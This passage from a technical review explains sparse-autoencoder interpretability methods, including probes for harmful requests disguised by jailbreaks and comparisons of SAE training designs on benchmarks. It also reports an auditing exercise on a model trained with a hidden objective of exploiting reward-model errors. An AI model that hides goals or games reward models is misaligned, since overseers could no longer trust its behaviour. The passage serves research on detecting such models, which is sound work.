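In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a question closer to a real audit. They wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). They trained probes on some kinds of jailbreak and tested them on others:

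| Probe | Training data | New kinds of data |
|---|---|---|
| All raw activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One latent | Failed to fit | Much worse |
| About 20 latents | Fitted well | Distinctly worse |

Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

This result also fits a concept divided among many latents, but another result from Smith and colleagues points to a different problem. They trained a probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction, rather than a few latents, and it also did significantly worse on the new data than a probe on the original activations. Composites can't explain this by themselves, because a dictionary of composites that reconstructed every activation perfectly would keep all the information such a probe could use. Some of what the probe needed must therefore have been in the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.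 The researchers also point out that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case no dictionary should be expected to have one latent for it.

The advantage of probes depends on having labelled examples. A probe can also learn an accidental feature of its training data, and it doesn't show that the model uses the direction it finds. Smith and colleagues used SAE latents to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the methods. Otherwise, the probes might have learned to detect the brackets.

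### Looking for concepts that nobody has named

An auditor can't train a probe for a problem they haven't thought of. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, first posted in 2025, argues that SAEs are most useful for discovering such unknown concepts. Simpler methods often work better for detection and steering, where the researcher specifies the concept in advance. A researcher who asks an open question, such as "What makes people click on a headline?", is still looking for the concept, and an SAE's dictionary offers thousands of readable candidates.

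The paper describes a study in which researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of headlines, selected latents that predicted how much attention each headline received, and had a language model describe those latents. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, and more of these were statistically significant than hypotheses from methods without an SAE.

Low recall does less damage here because researchers can stop using the latent once they have drawn a hypothesis from it. If a latent leads them to suspect that headlines about protests attract more readers, they can label every headline by whether it is about a protest and test the hypothesis on those labels. The labels then cover the protest headlines that the latent missed. The paper acknowledges that this correction isn't possible when the latent itself is the detector.

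The check can't recover a concept that no latent suggested. Composites make missing a concept more likely because each is more weakly correlated with the outcome than the whole concept is. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of headlines, and the five composites from the recall example divide it among themselves. If clicks depend only on the concept, the largest composite has 61% of the concept's correlation with clicks, so detecting it takes about 2.7 times as many headlines as detecting the whole concept. Each of the smallest has 30% of the correlation and takes about 11 times as many. With too few headlines, the study might find only the largest composite, or none. The description of a composite it did find might be too narrow, such as "protests in large cities" instead of "protests", although a researcher could notice this and test the broader idea.

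Discovery can also work in an audit. In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, using methods that included SAE latents, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, did not. A simpler search for texts with similar meanings also worked well on this model, so SAEs may not have been necessary.

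A team in this position doesn't need to find every occurrence of the objective, because one good clue can lead to the rest. A latent that fires on 40% of relevant texts has a 99% chance of firing on at least one of ten independent examples, and a latent that fires on 10% has a 65% chance. This assumes that some latent responds to the concept and that the team looks at it. Anthropic's exercise involved one model with one planted objective, which is not enough to estimate how often a search would fail. That would require many models with different planted objectives, and some with none, so that the teams couldn't assume there was something to find.

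## Whether dictionaries trained to separate concepts reduce the errors

Composite latents arise because standard training rewards an SAE for using few latents on each input. Researchers have changed the training objective in several ways to discourage composites and absorption. They have tested the resulting dictionaries much more on finding concepts than on steering or circuit analysis.

### Nested dictionaries

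A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, is several SAEs in one. For *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the researchers trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents also had to reconstruct the activations on their own, as did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Apart from a small term that revives unused latents, the loss is the sum of the five errors:

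L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from only the first m latents. Early latents appear in every reconstruction, so they tend to learn general concepts, and later ones can add detail.

In the variant of the coloured-shapes example where every triangle is blue, suppose "blue" is in the first group and "triangle" is in a later one. The first group has to reconstruct the colour of a blue triangle without the later group, so "blue" must fire, and "triangle" only needs to add the shape. If both latents are in the same group, every reconstruction contains both or neither, and absorption lowers the penalty as in an ordinary SAE.

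How well a Matryoshka SAE prevents composites such as "blue square" depends on the size of its smallest group. If that group has six latents, six atomic latents can reconstruct all nine objects, while six composites would cover only six of them. But if it has room for nine latents, all nine composites fit and still have the lower sparsity penalty. Common combinations could therefore survive in a real Matryoshka SAE. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) note in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that Matryoshka latents can remain redundant or composed.

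With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per first letter, while the standard SAE needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the standard SAE, so it left about 7% more variance unexplained. It also took about 50% longer to train.

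The researchers also gave the small groups less weight in the loss. This brought the language model's performance with reconstructed activations close to that of the standard SAE, but made absorption worse. Reducing absorption therefore seems to require somewhat worse reconstruction.

### Keeping decoder directions apart

OrtSAE, which Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues introduced in 2025, penalises a latent when its decoder direction is too similar to its nearest neighbour's. To save time, it searches for neighbours within random blocks of the dictionary. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a related penalty, the sum of the squared dot products between decoder directions, with the aim of changing one feature without disturbing others.

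In the coloured-shapes example, this kind of penalty favours the six atomic latents over the nine composites, which are more crowded. Like the crowding measure, it misses a "blue square" latent if blue and square always occur together. It can also make latents less accurate, because it separates the dictionary's directions without separating the model's features. If blue and square have a cosine of 0.2 in the model, two perpendicular latents can't both match them.

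Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, also look for similar decoder directions, but take into account how the latents fire across a batch of inputs. The name stands for cross-sample consistency regularization. For each latent i, they find the latent j with the most similar direction and add

ρ²(‖Zᵢ‖ + ‖Zⱼ‖)

to the loss, averaged over all latents and multiplied by a chosen weight. Here ρ is the cosine between the two directions (or zero if it is negative), and ‖Zᵢ‖ is the length of the vector that lists latent i's values on every input in the batch.

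Consider a batch with one blue circle, one blue square and one blue triangle. The table compares separate "blue" and "triangle" latents with the absorbing pair:

| | Separate | Absorbing |
|---|---|---|
| Values of "blue" | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Values of "triangle" | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, √2 |
| Sum of values (L1 penalty) | 4 | 3.41 |
| ‖Z‖ of "blue" plus ‖Z‖ of "triangle" | 2.73 | 2.83 |
| Cosine between directions | 0 | 0.71 |
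| C²R penalty for the pair | 0 | 1.41 |

The L1 penalty is lower with absorption because it is computed separately for each input. The sum of lengths is instead higher with absorption, because having "blue" fire on one more input adds relatively little to the sum when it already fires on others. The factor ρ² removes the penalty for perpendicular latents, so the method does not affect unrelated concepts.

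Jin and colleagues proved that the sum of lengths grows with absorption under a condition that depends on how strongly the two latents fire. The condition held for 88.1% of the 4,555 absorbing pairs they checked, and mostly failed where absorption was slight. They warn that the penalty may also suppress distinct features whose directions overlap.

### Training against a meta-SAE

The meta-SAE of Leask and colleagues analysed an SAE that had already finished training. Levinson trains the two together and penalises the main SAE for every decoder direction that the meta-SAE can reconstruct. If dᵢ is the direction of latent i and d̂ᵢ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, the penalty is

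pᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

and the main SAE's loss becomes

L = L(SAE) + λ₂ × average of pᵢ

The number σ² sets how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction gets worse. With Levinson's preferred value of 1, the penalty for a direction of length one is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect, 0.61 if half of the squared length is missing, and 0.37 if the reconstruction is zero. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE, which learns to reconstruct the new directions.

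The meta-SAE has to be small for this to work. With six meta-latents, it would reconstruct the six atomic directions of the coloured-shapes example as easily as the nine composites, so it would penalise both dictionaries equally. Levinson used 1,800 meta-latents for 20,480 latents.

On GPT-2 large, the best setting lowered the average co-occurrence between latents by 7.5%. Scores on an automated test of the latents' descriptions rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale from −1 to 1, though only 51.6% of matched latents improved. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A control with the penalty switched off showed no such changes. With a stronger penalty (λ₂ = 1), co-occurrence rose and reconstruction error was 13–20% higher.

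Lower co-occurrence is weak evidence that latents are atomic. Levinson measures co-occurrence with the phi coefficient, which is the correlation between whether one latent fires and whether another does, and averages its absolute value over all pairs. In the coloured-shapes example, two different colours never occur together and have a phi of −0.5, as do two different shapes, while any colour and any shape are independent and have a phi of 0. The average absolute value is 0.2 for the six atoms. Every pair of the nine composites has a phi of −0.125, so the composite dictionary averages 0.125 and scores better on this measure.

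Levinson's examples also mostly concern polysemantic latents. The standard SAE had one latent for the word "too", and joint training produced separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". This is an improvement, but it separates two meanings of a word rather than two features that occur together. The description of the original latent scored 0.727, and those of its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

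Levinson also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 9B with the same settings. Description scores rose by 8.6%, but the effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed, and these SAEs had not finished training.

### Trees of latents

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the dictionary by arranging latents in layers and assigning each latent either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child can fire only when its parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors after each layer, which encourages parents to be useful without their children. During training, an algorithm periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents that need more children.

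In such a tree, a parent latent fires whenever its child does. Ordinary training would not find this arrangement, because it violates Dorrell's condition for optimal dictionaries.

Two latents can satisfy the firing rule for a parent and child without representing related concepts. In one Tree SAE, a latent for times such as "today" and "morning" also fired weakly on political words, so a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" appeared to be its child. Cao and colleagues therefore also require both decoder directions to align with a probe for the child's concept. More pairs passed this test in their SAEs than in the other designs, though some pairs in the trees still failed it.

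Trees suit concepts with a single parent, such as "labrador" under "dog", better than independent attributes such as colour and shape. A blue square belongs under both blue and square, but each latent can have only one parent. If the colours are parents, each colour may need its own three shape children. The child under "blue" that fires on squares could then add only the square direction, which would help steering, but anyone looking for squares would have to find three latents, one under each colour.

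On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs scored close to Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, and slightly worse on the similarity between decoder directions. They reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and ordinary TopK SAEs, but many of their latents never fired.

### Tests of separation

Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs using the eight tests in SAEBench. Two tests cover reconstruction and automated descriptions. Two more measure absorption and how well a classifier detects a concept from one or a few latents. The remaining four change or remove latents:

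- RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change only one attribute, as in the Tokyo and Paris experiment.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted cue, such as using gender to predict profession. It tests whether removing a few latents makes the classifier rely on profession instead.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the latents for one class and tests whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.
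- The unlearning test suppresses latents related to dangerous biology and measures how much other knowledge the model keeps.

To move Paris to Japan, RAVEL records the latents' values on "Paris" and "Tokyo" and learns which of them to copy from Tokyo to Paris. It then decodes the result, puts it back into the model and checks the model's answers. The cause score is the share of attempts that change the target attribute, and the isolation score is the share of other attributes that stay the same. The final score is

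(cause + isolation) / 2

A dictionary with one latent per city could only copy everything about a city or nothing. Copying everything gives a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0, and copying nothing gives the reverse, so the final score is 0.5 either way. The same problem would arise in the coloured-shapes example if we used a red circle as the source to turn a blue square red. The only useful change with composite latents is to swap "blue square" for "red circle", which also changes the shape. If the latents were atoms, swapping "blue" for "red" would change only the colour and earn a perfect score.

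### Results for steering

In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs had the best scores on RAVEL, SCR and TPP, as well as on absorption and detection, when 40 to 200 latents were active. This is the best available evidence that changing the training objective can make interventions cleaner. But the advantage often disappeared with more than 200 active latents, and on SCR it did not appear in the smaller Pythia-160M.

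Jin and colleagues ran many of the same tests on their own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, all with 65,536 latents and about 100 active per token. "Similarity" in the table is the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's. The output score measures how close the model's predictions stay to its original predictions when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. A score of 1 means no change.

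| Design | Absorption | Similarity | SCR | TPP | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.333 | 0.035 | 0.005 | 0.962 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.187 | 0.117 | 0.037 | 0.960 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.006 | 0.962 |
| BatchTopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.099 | 0.105 | 0.023 | 0.963 |

C²R cut absorption by about two thirds and tripled the SCR score without harming reconstruction. On RAVEL, however, it performed about as well as the standard SAE, so lower absorption doesn't guarantee better control over separate attributes in the model's answers.

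The tests may disagree because they measure different things. SCR and TPP remove a limited number of latents and score the result with classifiers, so they penalise a dictionary that spreads a concept over many latents. RAVEL, unlike SCR and TPP, runs the language model on the changed activations. It also learns which latents to copy, so it may be able to handle a concept spread over several latents. But it can't divide a composite, and C²R's flat RAVEL score doesn't show whether C²R removed the composites that matter for these attributes.

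Similarity between directions did not predict the other results well. OrtSAE's latents were much less similar to each other than the Matryoshka SAE's, but its TPP score was barely above the standard SAE's and only a sixth of the Matryoshka SAE's. OrtSAE and C²R penalise similarity during training, so low similarity mainly shows that the penalty worked. When Jin and colleagues applied the C²R penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026 but similarity rose to 0.566, well above the standard SAE's value.

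In SAEBench, RAVEL and TPP scores were often best with more than 400 active latents, well above the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a tight limit on active latents forces several concepts into each one. Allowing more active latents might reduce composites without a new dictionary design, but the results would be harder to interpret, and precision in detecting concepts may fall.

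None of these tests covers the most common form of steering, amplifying a latent while the model writes freely. Levinson measured co-occurrence, descriptions and reconstruction, not steering. The matched comparison proposed earlier for composite and atomic latents would also work for comparing two dictionaries.

### Results for search

The gains in search are better established because absorption directly causes a latent to miss cases. In Jin and colleagues' experiments on first letters, Matryoshka SAEs, OrtSAE and C²R all had less absorption than the standard BatchTopK SAE. The designs ranked in the same order in Llama 3 8B, but in Qwen3 8B absorption was below 0.01 even in the standard SAE, so there was little to improve. Splitting was also low in Gemma even in the standard SAE, which needed an average of 1.10 latents per letter. C²R needed 1.04, a difference of one or two latents over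 the whole alphabet.

Even when a dictionary has less absorption, its latents can still miss instances of their concepts. In SAEBench, plain ReLU SAEs with more than 200 active latents were better than any other design at detecting a concept with a single latent, although they had worse absorption than the newer designs. In the adjective experiments described earlier, Matryoshka SAEs lost noun latents at about the same rate as other SAEs.

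Researchers can measure detection exactly only if they know the true features, so for *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated artificial activations from 16,384 features in a 768-dimensional space. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a child feature occurs only with its parent, and features vary in frequency and correlate with one another. The researchers matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and tested how well the latent's firing predicted that feature.

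Each of the five designs had 4,096 latents, too few to hold every feature, and those latents were imperfect detectors. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, while logistic-regression probes for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. Allowing more latents to fire raised recall and lowered precision, as it does in language models.

Every feature in this artificial data is a direction by construction, so the failures can't be due to the model representing concepts in a more complicated way. We don't know whether OrtSAE, C²R, Tree SAEs or joint training with a meta-SAE would do better, because the five designs did not include them.

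Better reconstruction did not help either. Matching pursuit SAEs select latents one at a time, subtracting each latent's contribution before selecting the next. They had the best reconstruction in SynthSAEBench but scored poorly on recovering and detecting features. As the features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but recovered the true features less well. Cao and colleagues also found that they reconstructed GPT-2's activations best but had more absorption and splitting than ordinary TopK SAEs.

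### Mixing in narrow dictionaries

A dictionary that is too small to hold all the features can mix correlated ones, even without any sparsity penalty. Suppose it has one latent, which fires with a value of 1 on blue objects, and that 20% of blue objects are large. If the latent writes only blue, the average squared error on blue objects is 0.2, because it misses the size of the large ones. If it writes blue + 0.2 large, the error falls to

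0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

The latent now adds a little largeness to every blue object because this is right on average. *Feature Hedging* (2025) shows this effect with two artificial features. The second feature occurred in 20% of cases where the first was present and in 10% of cases where it was absent. A narrow SAE mixed the two features when the L1 penalty was weak (0.001) but not when it was strong (0.1). An SAE with enough latents learned both features correctly.

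The usual remedies work against each other. Weakening the sparsity penalty can help in a large dictionary, where the penalty creates composites, but strengthening it can help in a small one, where reconstruction error creates the mixture. Making the dictionary larger reduces the mixing but leaves more latents available for composites such as "blue square".

Matryoshka SAEs are exposed to both problems because their first groups are small dictionaries that must reconstruct the whole activation. A "blue" latent in the first group might fire on every blue object but also add a little of whatever tends to accompany blue to the reconstruction. The better coverage would help a search for blue objects, but steering with the latent would still have side effects. In SynthSAEBench, the benefits seem to outweigh the mixing, since Matryoshka SAEs also matched the true directions best. For every design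 tested there, stronger correlations between features tended to improve reconstruction and slightly worsen detection.

### Fixing the concepts in advance

Researchers who know which concepts they want can define them with labels. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by learning a rotation of the activations and choosing some of the rotated coordinates to represent an attribute. It trains the rotation on pairs of prompts so that swapping those coordinates changes the model's answer in the intended way. *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024) tests SAEs on facts about cities and uses DAS as the upper reference point, because DAS learns its features for that task.

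El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, chose every concept in their dictionary before training. They used text representations from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, not a language model's activations. Each concept, such as blond hair or sitting in a car, has ten numbers of its own, which are zero for any prompt without the concept and have the same values for every prompt with it. They trained these numbers and the decoder on about 1,500 prompts, without a sparsity penalty.

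To change brown hair to blond, they set the numbers for brown hair to zero and inserted those for blond hair. This worked in every image they inspected, more than 50 in total, including combinations of hair and eye colour that did not occur with those scenes in the training prompts. The edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. The researchers note that hair colour may be an easy case.

A list of concepts prevents the SAE from inventing a "blue square" latent, but it doesn't guarantee pure directions. Suppose the list contains only the three colours, every triangle is blue, and the seven possible objects are equally common. The decoder direction that best reconstructs blue objects is

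blue + ⅓ (circle + square + triangle)

and the best one for red objects is red + ½ (circle + square). Replacing red with blue therefore also adds ⅓ triangle and removes some circle and square. A short list is a narrow dictionary, and anything missing from it can leak into the concepts that correlate with it. Adding the three shapes to the list would allow the decoder to separate them, but only if someone thought of labelling shape.

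The main drawback of supervised dictionaries is that they can't reveal concepts that nobody listed in advance. Martin-Linares and Ling consider the ability to do this the clearest advantage of SAEs over supervised methods. Supervised dictionaries also need labelled examples that combine the concepts in enough different ways to separate them. These limitations may be acceptable for steering towards a known attribute, but not for an open-ended audit, where the reason to use an SAE is to find unlisted concepts.

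### The missing test for circuits

Of the three uses, only circuit analysis has no direct before-and-after test in these studies. None of SAEBench's eight tests builds a circuit, and neither do the main experiments on Matryoshka SAEs, C²R, joint meta-SAE training or Tree SAEs. SCR adapts a method from Marks and colleagues' work on feature circuits, but it only removes latents and doesn't draw or check any edges.

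Less absorption should help in principle. If the "blue" latent fires on blue triangles, attribution can trace an output that depends on blue to a node with the right label. But some designs could make circuits worse. Any increase in reconstruction error moves more of the model's activity into error nodes. In a Tree SAE, a child can't fire without its parent, so an earlier node that switches off the parent also switches off the child. The graph could then contain an edge from that earlier node to the child that reflects only the dictionary's design, not a dependency in the model.

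Researchers could train a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on the same layers, with the same number of active latents, and build a circuit from each for the same task. They could compare how much each circuit relies on error nodes and how often its nodes recur across examples. They could then use minimal pairs to test which circuit better predicts what happens in the original model when one attribute changes.
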